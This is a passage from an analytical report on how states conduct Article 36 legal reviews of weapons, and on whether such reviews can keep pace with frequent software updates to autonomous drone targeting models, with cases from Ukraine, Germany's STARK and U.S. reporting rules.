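A model retrained to recognise tanks covered in tires would probably need a new review in Switzerland, because its performance has changed. Under the British wording in the compendium it might not, because the drone still attacks tanks. But in a 2016 statement, a year earlier, the British ministry promised a new review after any change in use or capability, and finding disguised tanks is arguably a new capability. The compendium is therefore a good guide to who does what, but is less reliable on exactly which modifications a country would review again.

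The Dutch option of setting a date for a new review is unusual and could be useful for software. An army that approved a targeting model for three months would have to review it again after that, even if no one thought the latest change was material. But the date isn't tied to software versions, so a manufacturer that updated its model every two weeks would release about six versions before the next review.

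None of the nine entries gives the length of a review in days or weeks, which is the figure that matters most for software updates. The British entry comes closest. According to it, the time depends entirely on the case, and a review can be fast or last as long as the weapon's development. American policy has a streamlined purchasing route for urgent needs, but it still requires the legal review. The route is for equipment that forces can field in less than two years. A drone maker working in two-week cycles would produce about 50 versions in two years.

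Sweden's delegation handles two or three reviews a year. One manufacturer sending a new model every two weeks would send 26 a year, roughly ten times as many. The delegation might still keep up, because its current figure reflects the projects that Swedish authorities bring to it and may be well below its capacity. Many of the 26 versions might also need no full review. But as far as the compendium shows, the delegation has never worked at anything like that pace, and Norway's minimum of two committee meetings a year suggests a similar expectation about how often weapons change.

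Belgium has the most practical arrangement for urgent cases. If the commission cannot convene in time, legal advisers alone assess whether the law might forbid any use of the weapon. The compendium's example is a force abroad that needs to use another state's ammunition. That state has probably fired the ammunition many times, so a lawyer can look up what it does. A newly trained model has no such history, so the adviser would have only the manufacturer's test results, if any exist.

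The compendium also gives no number of weapons that failed review, and such a number would be hard to interpret. Dutch reviewers warn the requesting service early when a refusal is likely, so that it can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. American developers can talk to a lawyer before they ask for a formal opinion, and Swedish reviewers encourage changes to the design. A ministry with no refusals on file might therefore have reviewers who approve everything or who stop bad projects before a refusal is written.

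### Changes since 2017

Some of these procedures have changed since SIPRI described them. The compendium cites the U.S. Army's 1979 regulation, which the Army replaced in 2019. The Pentagon also revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Australia's instruction of July 2020 cancelled an earlier one on the legal review of new weapons and covered the subject in general rules on when defence staff must consult Defence Legal. Staff must do so on any matter involving the study, development, adoption or acquisition of new or materially modified weapons. Contractors must too if their contracts say so, which could extend the duty to software suppliers. The instruction was to remain in effect until July 2023. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (The Conversation, March 2026) reported that a new policy commits the department to Article 36 reviews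 of AI in weapon systems, but described the policy as more like a statement of intent.

No later survey seems to have repeated SIPRI's questionnaire. The closest thing to an update is a series of expert meetings that Australia convened in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, where officials described their national practice. According to Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, experts from eight states attended the 2024 meeting: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the eight were already in the compendium. Wolf and colleagues describe the participants as like-minded and the practice of review as "far from universal". The Geneva meeting also relied on volunteers, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*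 (2025). Such meetings probably help states that already review weapons to do it better, but are less likely to reach states that don't review them.

Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski collected every written submission that states had made to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023, and examined what states had written about legal reviews. This method avoids some of the compendium's selection problem, because states wrote the submissions for other purposes, but it covers only states that chose to write something. In the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), they report that positions had hardly developed over the decade, and that states still differed over their practice and their legal obligations. The 2023 Sydney meeting identified several key challenges, including the question of what kind of modification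 should require a new review of an autonomous weapon. It also drew up 30 elements of possible good practice, which no state has to follow.

HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) reports that the ICRC held an expert exchange in Kyiv in April 2026 on reviewing weapons that many actors develop and modify.

### Relying on another state's review

Most of the treaty's parties have no known procedure, but they still buy weapons. Giacca said that many of them rely on information from manufacturers and on reviews by others. Under the handbook by Lawand and colleagues, these cannot replace the buyer's own review. Boulanin's explanation is that some states may lack the experience, technical expertise or money to evaluate a complex autonomous system. For example, a small defence ministry might have a few lawyers but no test range.

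States that review weapons also use one another's work, within limits. Belgium may use other states' test results. New Zealand considers foreign reviews and how other states have used the weapon. The Netherlands has the clearest rules. It never accepts a private manufacturer's assurance that its product complies with international law. It may accept the manufacturer's technical data, depending on the weapon and its experience with the company, but at the very least it checks the data against open sources. It can also accept a foreign government's legal assessment as an assurance if that government is willing to explain its reasoning, or if Dutch reviewers have dealt with that government's reviewers before.

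This seems a reasonable way to save effort if someone in the ministry can judge the foreign explanation. A state with no reviewers has to trust the other government's conclusion. The Pentagon does not let even its own services rely on each other's conclusions. The Navy may read the Army's review of a missile, but must get its own opinion before buying the same missile.

A correct foreign review can also be wrong for the buyer, because the two states may have accepted different law. American policy in 2017 treated cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, as legitimate weapons. New Zealand belongs to the 2008 treaty that bans them, and its reviewers take that treaty into account, so an American lawyer could properly approve a weapon that New Zealand may not use.

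Software updates make it less useful to rely on another state's review. Suppose a small state buys 200 attack drones from an American company, and its ministry relies on the U.S. Army's favourable opinion. American review records are classified, though the Pentagon can share some information when it exports a weapon, so the ministry probably gets a summary. Three months later the company retrains the targeting model. If the Army decides the change is minor, it writes no new opinion. If it does write one, it has no obvious reason to send it to every customer. The ministry then has a summary of an opinion about a model its drones no longer run. If the company had instead trained a special version for the buyer on a neighbouring state's vehicles, the Army might never have examined that version.

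Nakamitsu suggested in Vienna that governments should require manufacturers to carry out legal reviews in addition to those done by states. For a state in this position, the proposal could at least produce a document for each version, since the company knows when it has changed the model and what it changed. But the company also wants to sell the update, and a ministry without reviewers could not check its conclusions. Gisel proposed international cooperation, including money for countries that lack the means to do reviews, but that would take longer to help. Article 36 expected in 2016 that wider use of reviews would require significant new capacity around the world, and argued that international rules on autonomous weapons would deal with them more directly. Common rules would reduce the legal differences between buyer and seller, but someone would still have to test each new model in the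 places where the buyer meant to use it.

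## How much of the review record is public

States that review weapons usually explain their process but rarely reveal which weapons they have reviewed or what they decided. None of the nine states in the SIPRI compendium describes routinely publishing its reviews, and only Sweden and New Zealand describe a way for the public to request them.

A government can disclose that it has a review procedure, how the procedure works, that it reviewed a particular weapon, and the reasoning and result of that review. To judge whether review keeps up with software updates, outsiders also need to know which versions reviewers examined and when, and most governments disclose nothing that specific.

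### What each state discloses

The table covers the eleven states with known procedures. The first nine rows follow Boulanin and Verbruggen, though the American row also reflects reviews the U.S. Army published. The table was compiled without searching papers filed at the Geneva talks or answers given in parliaments, so a state may have disclosed more than its row shows.

| State | That a procedure exists | How it works | Which weapons it reviewed | Reasoning and results |
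|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Yes | Yes | Officials who need to know | Officials who need to know |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Decided case by case | Decided case by case |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Officials who need to know | Officials who need to know |
| New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Possibly, on request | Possibly, on request |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | No public access described | No public access described |
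| Sweden | Yes | Yes | On request, unless classified | On request, unless classified |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Some, mostly older weapons | Some, mostly older weapons |
| Australia | Yes | Partly | Not described | Not described |
| Israel | Yes | Not described | Not described | Not described |

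Sweden's review record looks the most open. Its rules on public access cover the record of the delegation's decisions and any official document that is not classified. At two or three reviews a year, a decade would produce 20 to 30 decisions, few enough for one researcher to read. It is unclear how much would be withheld as classified, but for a drone's targeting model, that might be everything useful.

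New Zealand's freedom of information law may also give the public access to review records, but its defence force began keeping an internal record of reviews only in the decade before 2017. Belgium does not classify its review documents but restricts them to officials who need them. Norway's committee reports every year to the chief of defence, and a directive under the country's 2016 defence plan called for databases on reviews. If those databases include dates, Norway could fairly easily calculate its average review time.

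Officials sometimes disclose a little more. Dutch officials told SIPRI that they had extensively modified one opinion in 2015, but the compendium does not identify the weapon. Belgian officials said that their commission had used impact tests on non-lethal projectiles to recommend safe firing distances.

The U.S. Department of Defense publishes its rules for reviewing weapons but classifies its review records, on the grounds that they contain companies' proprietary data and classified information. It published its answers to SIPRI "in the interests of transparency" and listed ten directives, manuals and regulations that anyone can read. One Air Force rule even specifies who reviews weapons from the service's most secret programmes.

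### Reviews that became public

W. Hays Parks, the former Army reviewer, wrote most of the American reviews known to be public. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare* lists five memoranda published in The Army Lawyer, a journal for military lawyers. They cover expanding ammunition for counterterrorism, lasers used against people, experimental rifles, open-tip sniper ammunition and the combat shotgun. The Air Force JAG Corps' *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War* confirms that only some of Parks's reviews are public.

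The sniper memorandum contains enough detail for an outsider to challenge its conclusion. An 1899 declaration bans bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. Parks had to decide whether the ban covered the sniper bullet, which had a small opening at its tip, much like a hollow-point bullet. According to the memorandum, testers closed the opening on some bullets and found them less accurate. They also tried other manufacturers' bullets. Some batches came close, but none of these bullets matched the open-tip bullet consistently. A critic can see what the Army compared and could ask, for example, for more evidence about wounds.

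The American military released only a short list of conclusions from its legal review of the Active Denial System, a non-lethal weapon that heats the skin with a beam. The list includes the conclusions that operators can direct the beam at a lawful target and that no specific rule prohibits the weapon. Outsiders can see from the list which questions the lawyers asked, but they cannot check the answers.

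Another of Parks's cases bears more directly on updates. It appears in slides from 2012 on the website of NDIA, an American defence industry association. In September 2003, Army lawyers approved a new 6.8-millimetre cartridge after ballistics tests at an FBI facility. They then asked the FBI to cut open bullets from the production line, and these bullets had a deep cavity that the test ammunition did not have. The Army withdrew its approval, and from then on reviewers had every new type of bullet cut open.

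The product had changed between testing and production, and the lawyers found out because someone looked inside. Part of this check is easier with a targeting model, because a technician can compare the file on the drone with the file the testers used and see within seconds whether they are identical. But if they differ, only a new test will show how the model's behaviour has changed.

Five web searches for released American reviews found none of an autonomous weapon. A published review may still exist, because the searches did not look specifically for autonomous weapons or cover other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. A recent American review would be a surprising find,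 since the defence department is unlikely to publish a legal opinion on a weapon whose existence it has not confirmed.

### Reports to legislatures

The compendium describes annual reports in Sweden and Norway that go to the government and the chief of defence. The United States has gone further by requiring reports to Congress. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) describes Pentagon officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through senior review.

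The U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to give the defence committees four lists every year until the end of 2029:

- weapons that senior officials approved, with dates
- weapons that received a waiver from senior review, with dates
- weapons under review
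- weapons that did not win approval

The first report was due on 31 December 2025. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish it. Two web searches and one news search found no public copy of the first one. The committees may have received it and not released it, or the Pentagon may not have delivered it on time.

Congress added to these duties a year later. Its *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Pentagon to tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It also extends three of the four lists to legal reviews, so the committees should now learn which autonomous weapons are in legal review, which had the legal review waived and which failed it. The list of approvals still covers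 only those by senior officials.

Even with all four lists, a member of Congress could answer only some of the questions about pace. If a report listed 12 weapons approved, three under review and two not approved, the refusal rate would be two out of 14 decisions, or about 14 per cent, not counting weapons that developers withdrew before a decision. But the committees could not work out how long each review took, because the law requires the dates of approvals but not of submissions. The lists also cover weapons rather than versions, so a drone that had received 26 new targeting models since its approval could appear just once.

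The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a June 2026 bill that has not become law, would make the Pentagon's chief testing office publish standards for testing the AI components of autonomous weapons. The standards would include benchmarks for reliability and security, and would be unclassified as far as practicable. The bill would also require reports to Congress every six months. Outsiders would then know the standards for an update but not its test results.

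Congress also has its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which publishes reports. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's October report as a "rare look inside" military AI projects. The office surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The survey was not about legal reviews and covered only a small share of the projects, but it is a useful precedent because it published figures about military AI without explaining how an enemy could defeat a particular weapon.

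### The argument over secrecy

The best reason for keeping reviews secret is that they can reveal a weapon's weaknesses. A proper review of a targeting model would record the conditions in which the model fails. If an enemy read that tires on a tank confuse a drone's model, it would put tires on all its tanks. Restrictions on a weapon's use can be just as revealing. If an enemy learned that a drone was approved only for open country, it would know to park its vehicles in villages.

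Governments also want to protect legal advice. In a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, the U.S. government (2026) defended withholding an entire memorandum on whether the president could lawfully take a potential military action. It relied on a freedom of information exemption and the privilege for presidential communications. The memorandum was not a weapons review, and that privilege seems a poor fit for an Army lawyer's opinion on a cartridge. Still, a government could argue that its weapons lawyers will be less frank if they expect the public to read their advice. Parks's published memoranda suggest that this is not always a serious problem, although the Army may have chosen to publish reviews it was comfortable defending.

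The third concern is suppliers' commercial secrets, which both the Dutch and the Americans give as a reason to restrict access. Goussac and Liivoja note in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can also keep information from the state's own reviewers. That seems worse than keeping it from the public, since a lawyer who cannot see how a company trained its model may approve something unlawful. A ministry could obtain some of this information by requiring access in the purchase contract.

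Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have legitimate reasons to protect the results of reviews and the technical details, but they ask for some openness about how a state conducts its reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. They argue that other states need this because military AI has no international inspection system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Boulanin made a similar case in 2015, adding that published procedures would help states that want to set up their own reviews.

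This reply addresses the worry about capabilities well, because an enemy learns very little from a list of committee members. But it does not help much with the question of pace, since a state could publish all its rules without revealing that its reviewers were six months behind.

Outsiders would learn more from counts, most of which would be safe to publish. Every six months, a defence ministry could state how many new weapons and updates its reviewers received, how many they refused or restricted, and the median time to a decision. It could also state how many updates reached troops without a new review because officials judged them minor. The ministry wouldn't have to name a weapon or describe a fault. There could still be some risk for a small force with only one kind of drone, because the enemy might infer from a sudden rise in updates that its new camouflage was working. Publishing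 combined totals for all weapons a year late would probably remove most of that risk. Of the states in the compendium, Sweden comes closest to publishing such counts, with a rough annual total.

### What outsiders cannot calculate

Without counts and dates, nobody outside government can calculate a state's refusal rate, its review times or the share of updates it reviews. That share matters most for software, because an army can make its reviews look fast by sending few updates to the lawyers.

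Suppose two armies each release 100 updates to their drones in a year. One sends 90 for legal review, and the other sends ten and treats the rest as minor. If each review takes five days, both armies can truthfully say that their lawyers decide within a week, and their published procedures could be identical. The second army may have good reasons for treating so many updates as minor, or it may have put dozens of untested models into use.

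The lack of figures also makes it hard to assess complaints about delay. NPR quotes a January 2026 speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Hegseth may be right about the department as a whole, but no public figures show how much of that time, if any, its lawyers spend on weapons reviews. There are also no public figures to confirm or refute the suspicion that the lawyers are being rushed.

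## Observations from Ukraine and other recent wars

Ukraine has cut the official time for admitting a new weapon to ten days, and the five documents that the manufacturer must submit do not include a legal review. The defence ministry's lawyers review some weapons separately, but the only finding they describe in the weapons review chapter of the ministry's 2024 report on the law of war concerns explosive devices for use against infantry, not software.

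Much of the evidence about Ukraine comes from companies that want orders and a government that wants weapons and money from abroad, and both benefit from a reputation for speed. Nobody seems to have published a count of changes to the targeting software on a fielded drone.

### How fast weapons change

Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war has shortened development cycles from years to "weeks or even days". This may well be true of many products, but Phachulia gives no measurements and applies the phrase to government and industry as well as to weapons.

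The available figures mostly count drones, models and companies. Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, collects several in *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (Articles of War, 2025). The Ukrainian news agency UNN adds a forecast of output in *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment*. First-person-view drones, which appear twice in the table, are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

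| Figure | Date | Who supplied it | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 300 drone models in Ukrainian use | 2024 | Oleksandra Molloy, cited in Articles of War | How often each model changed |
| More than 500 Ukrainian drone manufacturers | 2025 | A commentator quoted in Articles of War | How many make attack drones |
| About 1,500 Ukrainian defence technology companies | 2026 | Phachulia | How many make drones |
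| More than a million first-person-view drones made in Ukraine | 2024 | The New York Times, cited in Articles of War | How many designs they represent |
| 4,000 first-person-view drones a day made in Russia | 2025 | Russia's own claim, cited in Articles of War | Whether the rate lasted |
| Up to 10 million Ukrainian drones a year | 2025 | UNN | How many the state would order |

A reviewer would want separate figures for how quickly hardware, radios and targeting software change. A new warhead can change the wounds a drone inflicts, and a retrained targeting model can change what it attacks, though the update may look trivial from the outside. A new radio frequency usually raises no legal question, and it is probably the fastest change engineers can make to a drone. If the changes that take days are mostly to radios, weapons review has a much smaller problem than reports of rapid updates suggest.

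If each of 300 models received one update a month, reviewers would face 3,600 updates a year, or about 14 every working day. If only 30 of the models had targeting software, and only changes to that software needed review, reviewers would face 360 a year, or one or two every working day. A small team might manage that if testers supplied test results in time. The monthly rate and the figure of 30 are assumptions, and the real numbers could easily be several times higher or lower.

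### From a complaint at the front to a new version

If a Ukrainian unit's attack drones lose contact with their pilots near a Russian trench line, soldiers may first try to fix the problem themselves. Meier describes troops who modified drones to drop hand grenades and fitted them with anti-tank weapons, cluster munitions and fragmentation warheads. Some of these changes affect a weapon's accuracy or the injuries it causes, so they matter a great deal legally, and a workshop near the front can probably make them without telling the ministry.

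If the job needs an engineer, the unit can go to the manufacturer. Phachulia describes constant interaction between front-line units and developers. The Ukrainian government supports this interaction through BRAVE1, a platform that connects companies with the military and helps prototypes reach deployment sooner.

The manufacturer then has to test its new version. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Only five documents* that companies may do this themselves. A company that cannot may ask to use a military training ground, but the ministry warns that this may take longer. The possible delay gives companies some incentive to avoid independent testing.

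Next, the ministry admits the model for military use. The government shortened this step to 20 days on 21 November 2023, and the defence minister approved a ten-day procedure on 28 May 2024. The manufacturer submits:

- a letter describing the weapon and its purpose
- a test programme
- a test report that confirms each declared characteristic
- draft technical specifications
- a set of design documents

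Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has a military representative verify the design documents before a temporary commission considers the file. The ten-day limit applies to a complete and correct file and doesn't include the company's own testing. The ministry credits the earlier 20-day limit with a significant increase in new equipment, but doesn't say how large the increase was or how long real cases take on average.

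A lawyer reviewing the weapon could use the test report, but the report only has to confirm what the manufacturer chose to declare. If a company declares only a drone's range, speed and payload, the report can be complete even if nobody has tested whether the targeting model mistakes tractors for guns.

The state also had to make it possible to buy drones quickly. According to StateWatch (2026), Ukrainian law previously had no rules for producing, buying and supplying drones, which held manufacturers back. An experimental project that began in March 2023 let private companies expand production to hundreds of thousands of drones a year. The project was due to end in March 2025, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law* reports that the government replaced it with rules that last as long as martial law does.

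Since February 2025, Ukraine has been able to accept deliveries of drones and jamming equipment without sending a representative. UNN reports that the manufacturer can instead issue a quality certificate for each item, based on its own tests, and is responsible for the certificate's accuracy. A second change that month simplified purchases of "codified or non-codified systems". Codification is part of the admission process, so the state apparently buys some drones that have not completed that process.

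The last step is to update drones that units already have. The ministry's guidance to manufacturers covers new models but does not mention software updates for those already in service. If a retrained AI model counted as a new weapon, the ten-day procedure would take up most of a two-week update cycle. Given reports of changes within days, companies probably send most updates straight to units after whatever testing they think is enough.

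Troops give manufacturers quick feedback, which is a check on quality. They will soon complain about a drone that misses tanks, but they may never learn that a drone mistook a civilian car for a military one, especially if the drone destroyed its own camera in the attack. Proelium Law, a law firm, describes a Ukrainian scheme that could make this bias in feedback worse. Soldiers upload drone footage to Delta, the military's shared information system, to verify each kill, and the most effective units receive more equipment. The footage could be useful for retraining a model. But crews have much more reason to upload footage of a burning tank than of a burning tractor, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the model's mistakes.

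Ukraine had good reasons to remove some of these checks. Renic and Christensen (2024), in *Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict*, describe a "low-regulation environment", which they attribute to Russia's threat to Ukraine's survival. They advise Denmark to consider the advantages and risks of Ukraine's approach, and not to copy it. This seems right, because a country at peace can wait a month for a better test report, while a Ukrainian brigade could lose many lives by waiting that long.

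### STARK's update system

The German company STARK makes Virtus, a loitering munition, which is a weapon that can stay in the air while it waits for a target and then dive on it. STARK says it has deployed Virtus in Ukraine, including in missions that combined reconnaissance with strikes.

The company and IBM Germany have developed STARK Continuum, a system for updating drones in combat zones. UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield* describes how it works, citing another Ukrainian outlet that cites the German outlet hartpunkt. New software goes onto German military servers and then over the armed forces' network to each drone, so nobody has to carry it on a memory stick that might contain malware. Operators could install software for a particular mission just before launch and update drones that have been in storage for a long time, although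 older ones may also need new hardware.

This makes delivery faster but has no effect on how long testing or legal review takes. It could add to the reviewers' work if each mission had its own software. A new map for one mission is probably harmless, but a new list of target types is not. The system would help reviewers in one way: every version passes through servers that the German military controls, so an official could block any version that lacked a test report or legal decision. UNN's report does not mention such a rule.

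It is also unclear whether Ukraine can make full use of the system, because the system depends on the German network. A Ukrainian unit would need access to that network or a separate arrangement with the company. Under a separate arrangement, a German reviewer might never see the versions that Ukraine used.

Germany is also buying Virtus, but it has treated the weapon differently from Ukraine. STARK (2026) announced a framework agreement that the German parliament's budget committee approved on 25 February 2026. The company expected to start deliveries that year, but the contract provides for full delivery of several thousand within two years "following successful qualification". Extensive joint testing had already taken place. Ukraine was therefore using Virtus in combat before Germany had finished qualifying it. Ukraine may have run its own tests, and qualification is mainly a technical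 matter. Both countries belong to Additional Protocol I, so they have the same duty under Article 36 however much technical risk each accepts.

### Jamming, and guidance after the link is lost

A first-person-view drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. An enemy jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is strong enough, the pilot loses the video or control of the drone. This often happens close to the target, where jammers tend to be.

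Engineers can respond to jamming in several ways, with very different implications for legal review. Changing frequency keeps the pilot in control, but the enemy can start to jam the new one. Engineers can also replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone. Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* describes fibre-optic drones as immune to interference. The pilot can still call off an attack at the last second, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

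Guidance software is another way to counter jamming. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle in the video. The software then follows the vehicle from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even after the pilot's screen goes blank. Renic and Christensen report that militaries favour autonomous drones partly to offset jamming. Phachulia also links jamming to rapid advances in AI-aided autonomous navigation and targeting.

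In a hypothetical case, a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its radio link 400 metres from a crewed vehicle it is targeting. It then flies without pilot control for 20 seconds. In that time the crew might climb out and surrender, or a civilian car might stop beside the vehicle, and the pilot could not intervene.

Many older weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled once fired, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence partly bases its legal case for attack drones on the operator's control. Its 2024 report describes them as means of warfare that give an opportunity to "amend (or deny) the mission in real time". If a drone guides itself after losing its link, the operator no longer has that opportunity at the end of the flight. An update that added this guidance would change the drone's capability, so the British wording, for example, would require a new review.

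The enemy can respond by hiding the vehicle behind smoke or a net so that the software loses track of it. Engineers then have to decide whether the drone should give up, search for the same vehicle, or attack the nearest one that looks similar. In the last case, the software is choosing a target that no human picked. A few lines of code could therefore turn a guided drone into an autonomous weapon, even though the release notes might mention only better performance in smoke. A reviewer would need to know what the drone does after it loses its target, and a test report that gave only the overall hit rate would not show this.

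*Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, written for Ukraine's forces by the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, recommends that an autonomous system that loses communication or control should automatically switch to a safe mode. It could return to base, shut down or neutralise itself. A drone that did this whenever it was jammed would lose most of the military benefit of guidance software. The recommendation may be compatible with using such software if "loss of control" does not include a drone that is still following the target its pilot marked. But the guidelines do not specify this, and a manufacturer trying to overcome jamming will probably choose the interpretation that lets the drone hit its target.

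Phachulia writes that each side rapidly counters every innovation, which makes any technical advantage temporary. These countermeasures can also make the evidence for a legal review out of date. For example, test results from before the enemy started using smoke would be a poor guide to how a drone behaves afterwards, even if its software had not changed.

### How autonomous the weapons were in 2025 and 2026

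Humans still seem to have chosen the targets for most Ukrainian drone attacks in 2025, although software increasingly handled the flight and sometimes the last part of the attack. The evidence for this is thin and comes mostly from people with an interest in how autonomy is described.

The best-described case is Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software coordinates groups of drones. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which an officer said his unit had used the software in more than 100 operations. The unit usually flew three drones, often one for reconnaissance and two for attack. Other units had flown up to eight, and the company had tested the software with 25. With the software, a mission needed three people instead of nine.

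According to the developers, the operator selects the drones and decides whether to strike, while the software works out how to hit the target. The company's chief executive said that operators "set the target and the drones do the rest". If that is accurate, the system does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human picks the target. But the system can still reassign roles among the drones when one fails, so the operator may not know which drone will attack or from which direction.

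Ukrainian forces first used the software about a year earlier, to lay mines. They later used it to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. This change in use is larger than most updates to a targeting model. If swarm attacks are a method of warfare, as Buchan holds, Article 36 would require a review before forces moved from laying mines to attacking.

Accounts of how widely units use the software also differ. Kryzhanivska found that some specialist outlets said it was still being tested or cited isolated cases, while others wrote of "regular use". The figure of 100 operations comes from one unit, so it does not show how widely other units use the software. In June 2026 Phachulia still described Ukraine's swarm capabilities as being at an early stage.

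Autonomy in the final approach may be more common than companies admit. Kryzhanivska quotes Marc Lange, a strategic adviser, who argued that a human performs much worse than an automated system in the last stretch of an attack. Lange wrote that Ukrainian companies "won't advertise this" but have long had the feature. The claim comes from a LinkedIn post without supporting data, but it is believable because many foreign buyers want a human in control, which gives manufacturers a motive to play down their drones' autonomy. Manufacturers also have a motive to exaggerate how fast they update their drones.

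Political speeches are less informative. At a defence industry event in April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that unmanned ground vehicles and drones had captured an enemy position without infantry, for the first time in the war (quoted in Phachulia). Unmanned vehicles are not necessarily autonomous, and soldiers may have steered all of them from a safe distance.

### What legal review Ukraine performs

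Ukraine has been bound by Additional Protocol I since 1989, when it was still a Soviet republic. It does review weapons, though it was not one of the nine states whose procedures SIPRI (2017) described. The defence ministry wrote in its 2024 report that its Legal Department was carrying out reviews ad hoc while it developed a permanent system.

The report describes one review, in which lawyers had to decide whether the treaty against anti-personnel mines prohibited explosive devices called PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200. They found that it did not, so long as soldiers operate the devices by remote control and cannot fit a detonator that the victim sets off. Forces may therefore use them under the separate protocol on mines and booby-traps.

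This finding depends on two facts about the device that an inspector can check. If someone redesigned it to accept a tripwire, the lawyers' conclusion would no longer apply. A review of a drone could include similar conditions, such as that a pilot marks every target and that the drone never looks for another one. Engineers would then know that an update which broke either condition needed a new review. But an inspector can see whether a device accepts a tripwire by looking at it, while finding out what a drone does after it loses its target requires tests.

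The ministry planned to make review a permanent part of buying weapons. A commission with a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist would first check specific treaty bans and restrictions, then the general principles of the law of war. At each stage it could prohibit a weapon or allow it with limits. For an autonomous drone with an ordinary explosive charge, the treaty checks would take little time, and nearly all the work would be in applying the general principles. The commission would have no software engineer unless the weapons specialist was one.

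The ministry expected to adopt the procedure by the end of 2024, but searches in English and Ukrainian found no sign that it has. *Information of Ukraine pursuant to paragraph 12 of the General Assembly resolution*, a 2026 government submission to the United Nations, lists many laws and orders that implement the Protocols, on subjects from prisoners of war to the marking of protected buildings, but none on weapons review. The list includes a 2017 defence ministry instruction on the law of war, so officials were willing to mention the ministry's own orders. The omission makes it more likely that the procedure is still unfinished, but the ministry could also have adopted it without publishing it.

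Ukraine may review its drones even though it has not published a procedure for doing so. The ministry wrote that its lawyers closely monitor new weapons to make sure they comply with Article 36. They may have written dozens of opinions on drones and kept them secret, as most other states would. But there is no public evidence that anyone has reviewed a Ukrainian targeting model, and the ministry's instructions to manufacturers do not call for such a review.

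Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also had political reasons to publish its report. In the ministry's *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*, Lieutenant Colonel Inna Zavorotko called the report a way to show partners that Ukraine could be trusted with weapons, and a call for more military aid. Zavorotko and another ministry lawyer, Captain Oleksii Plotnikov, wrote in Articles of War's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) that it could also be seen as a response to Russian disinformation about Ukrainian violations. The report's general assurances therefore deserve some caution, but its statement that the permanent procedure did not yet exist is more credible, since the ministry gained nothing by making it.

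Ukraine's military doctrine on unmanned systems, dated 1 January 2024, covers autonomous weapons. It defines unmanned systems to include equipment that can perform tasks autonomously, by remote control or according to a set plan. Geneva Call's guidelines quote this definition and recommend three steps before anyone uses an autonomous system in combat: technical certification, a legal review under Article 36, and a check that the emergency stop works. Ukraine is already obliged to conduct the legal review.

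The guidelines also include a checklist for crews, who should confirm before launch that the drone's sensors, communications and software work. Crews do not have to confirm that the software is the version that passed certification or review. The guidelines recommend detailed mission logs with the date, place, target, munitions and results, but do not mention the software version. Recording it would take a crew a few seconds and would let an investigator find out whether a series of mistakes began with a particular update.

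### Russia and Israel

Russia has the same duty under Article 36 as Ukraine, but there seems to be no public account of its review procedure as detailed as even the short one in Ukraine's report. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia reviews its drones in secret or not at all. Meier describes Russian weapons development as more centralised and slower to adapt than Ukraine's. Central control could make it easier to require a review of every version, since fewer people would be making changes, but there is no evidence that Russia uses it for this purpose.

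Russian drones' harm to civilians is better documented. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* reports that United Nations monitors found short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. The monitors documented attacks in which operators deliberately targeted people who were driving, cycling or walking. A weapons review would probably not have prevented those attacks, because a reviewer considers a weapon's normal or expected use, and a drone that a pilot can steer accurately is a lawful weapon even if some pilots use it unlawfully. These figures therefore can't show whether Russia carries out reviews or how good they are.

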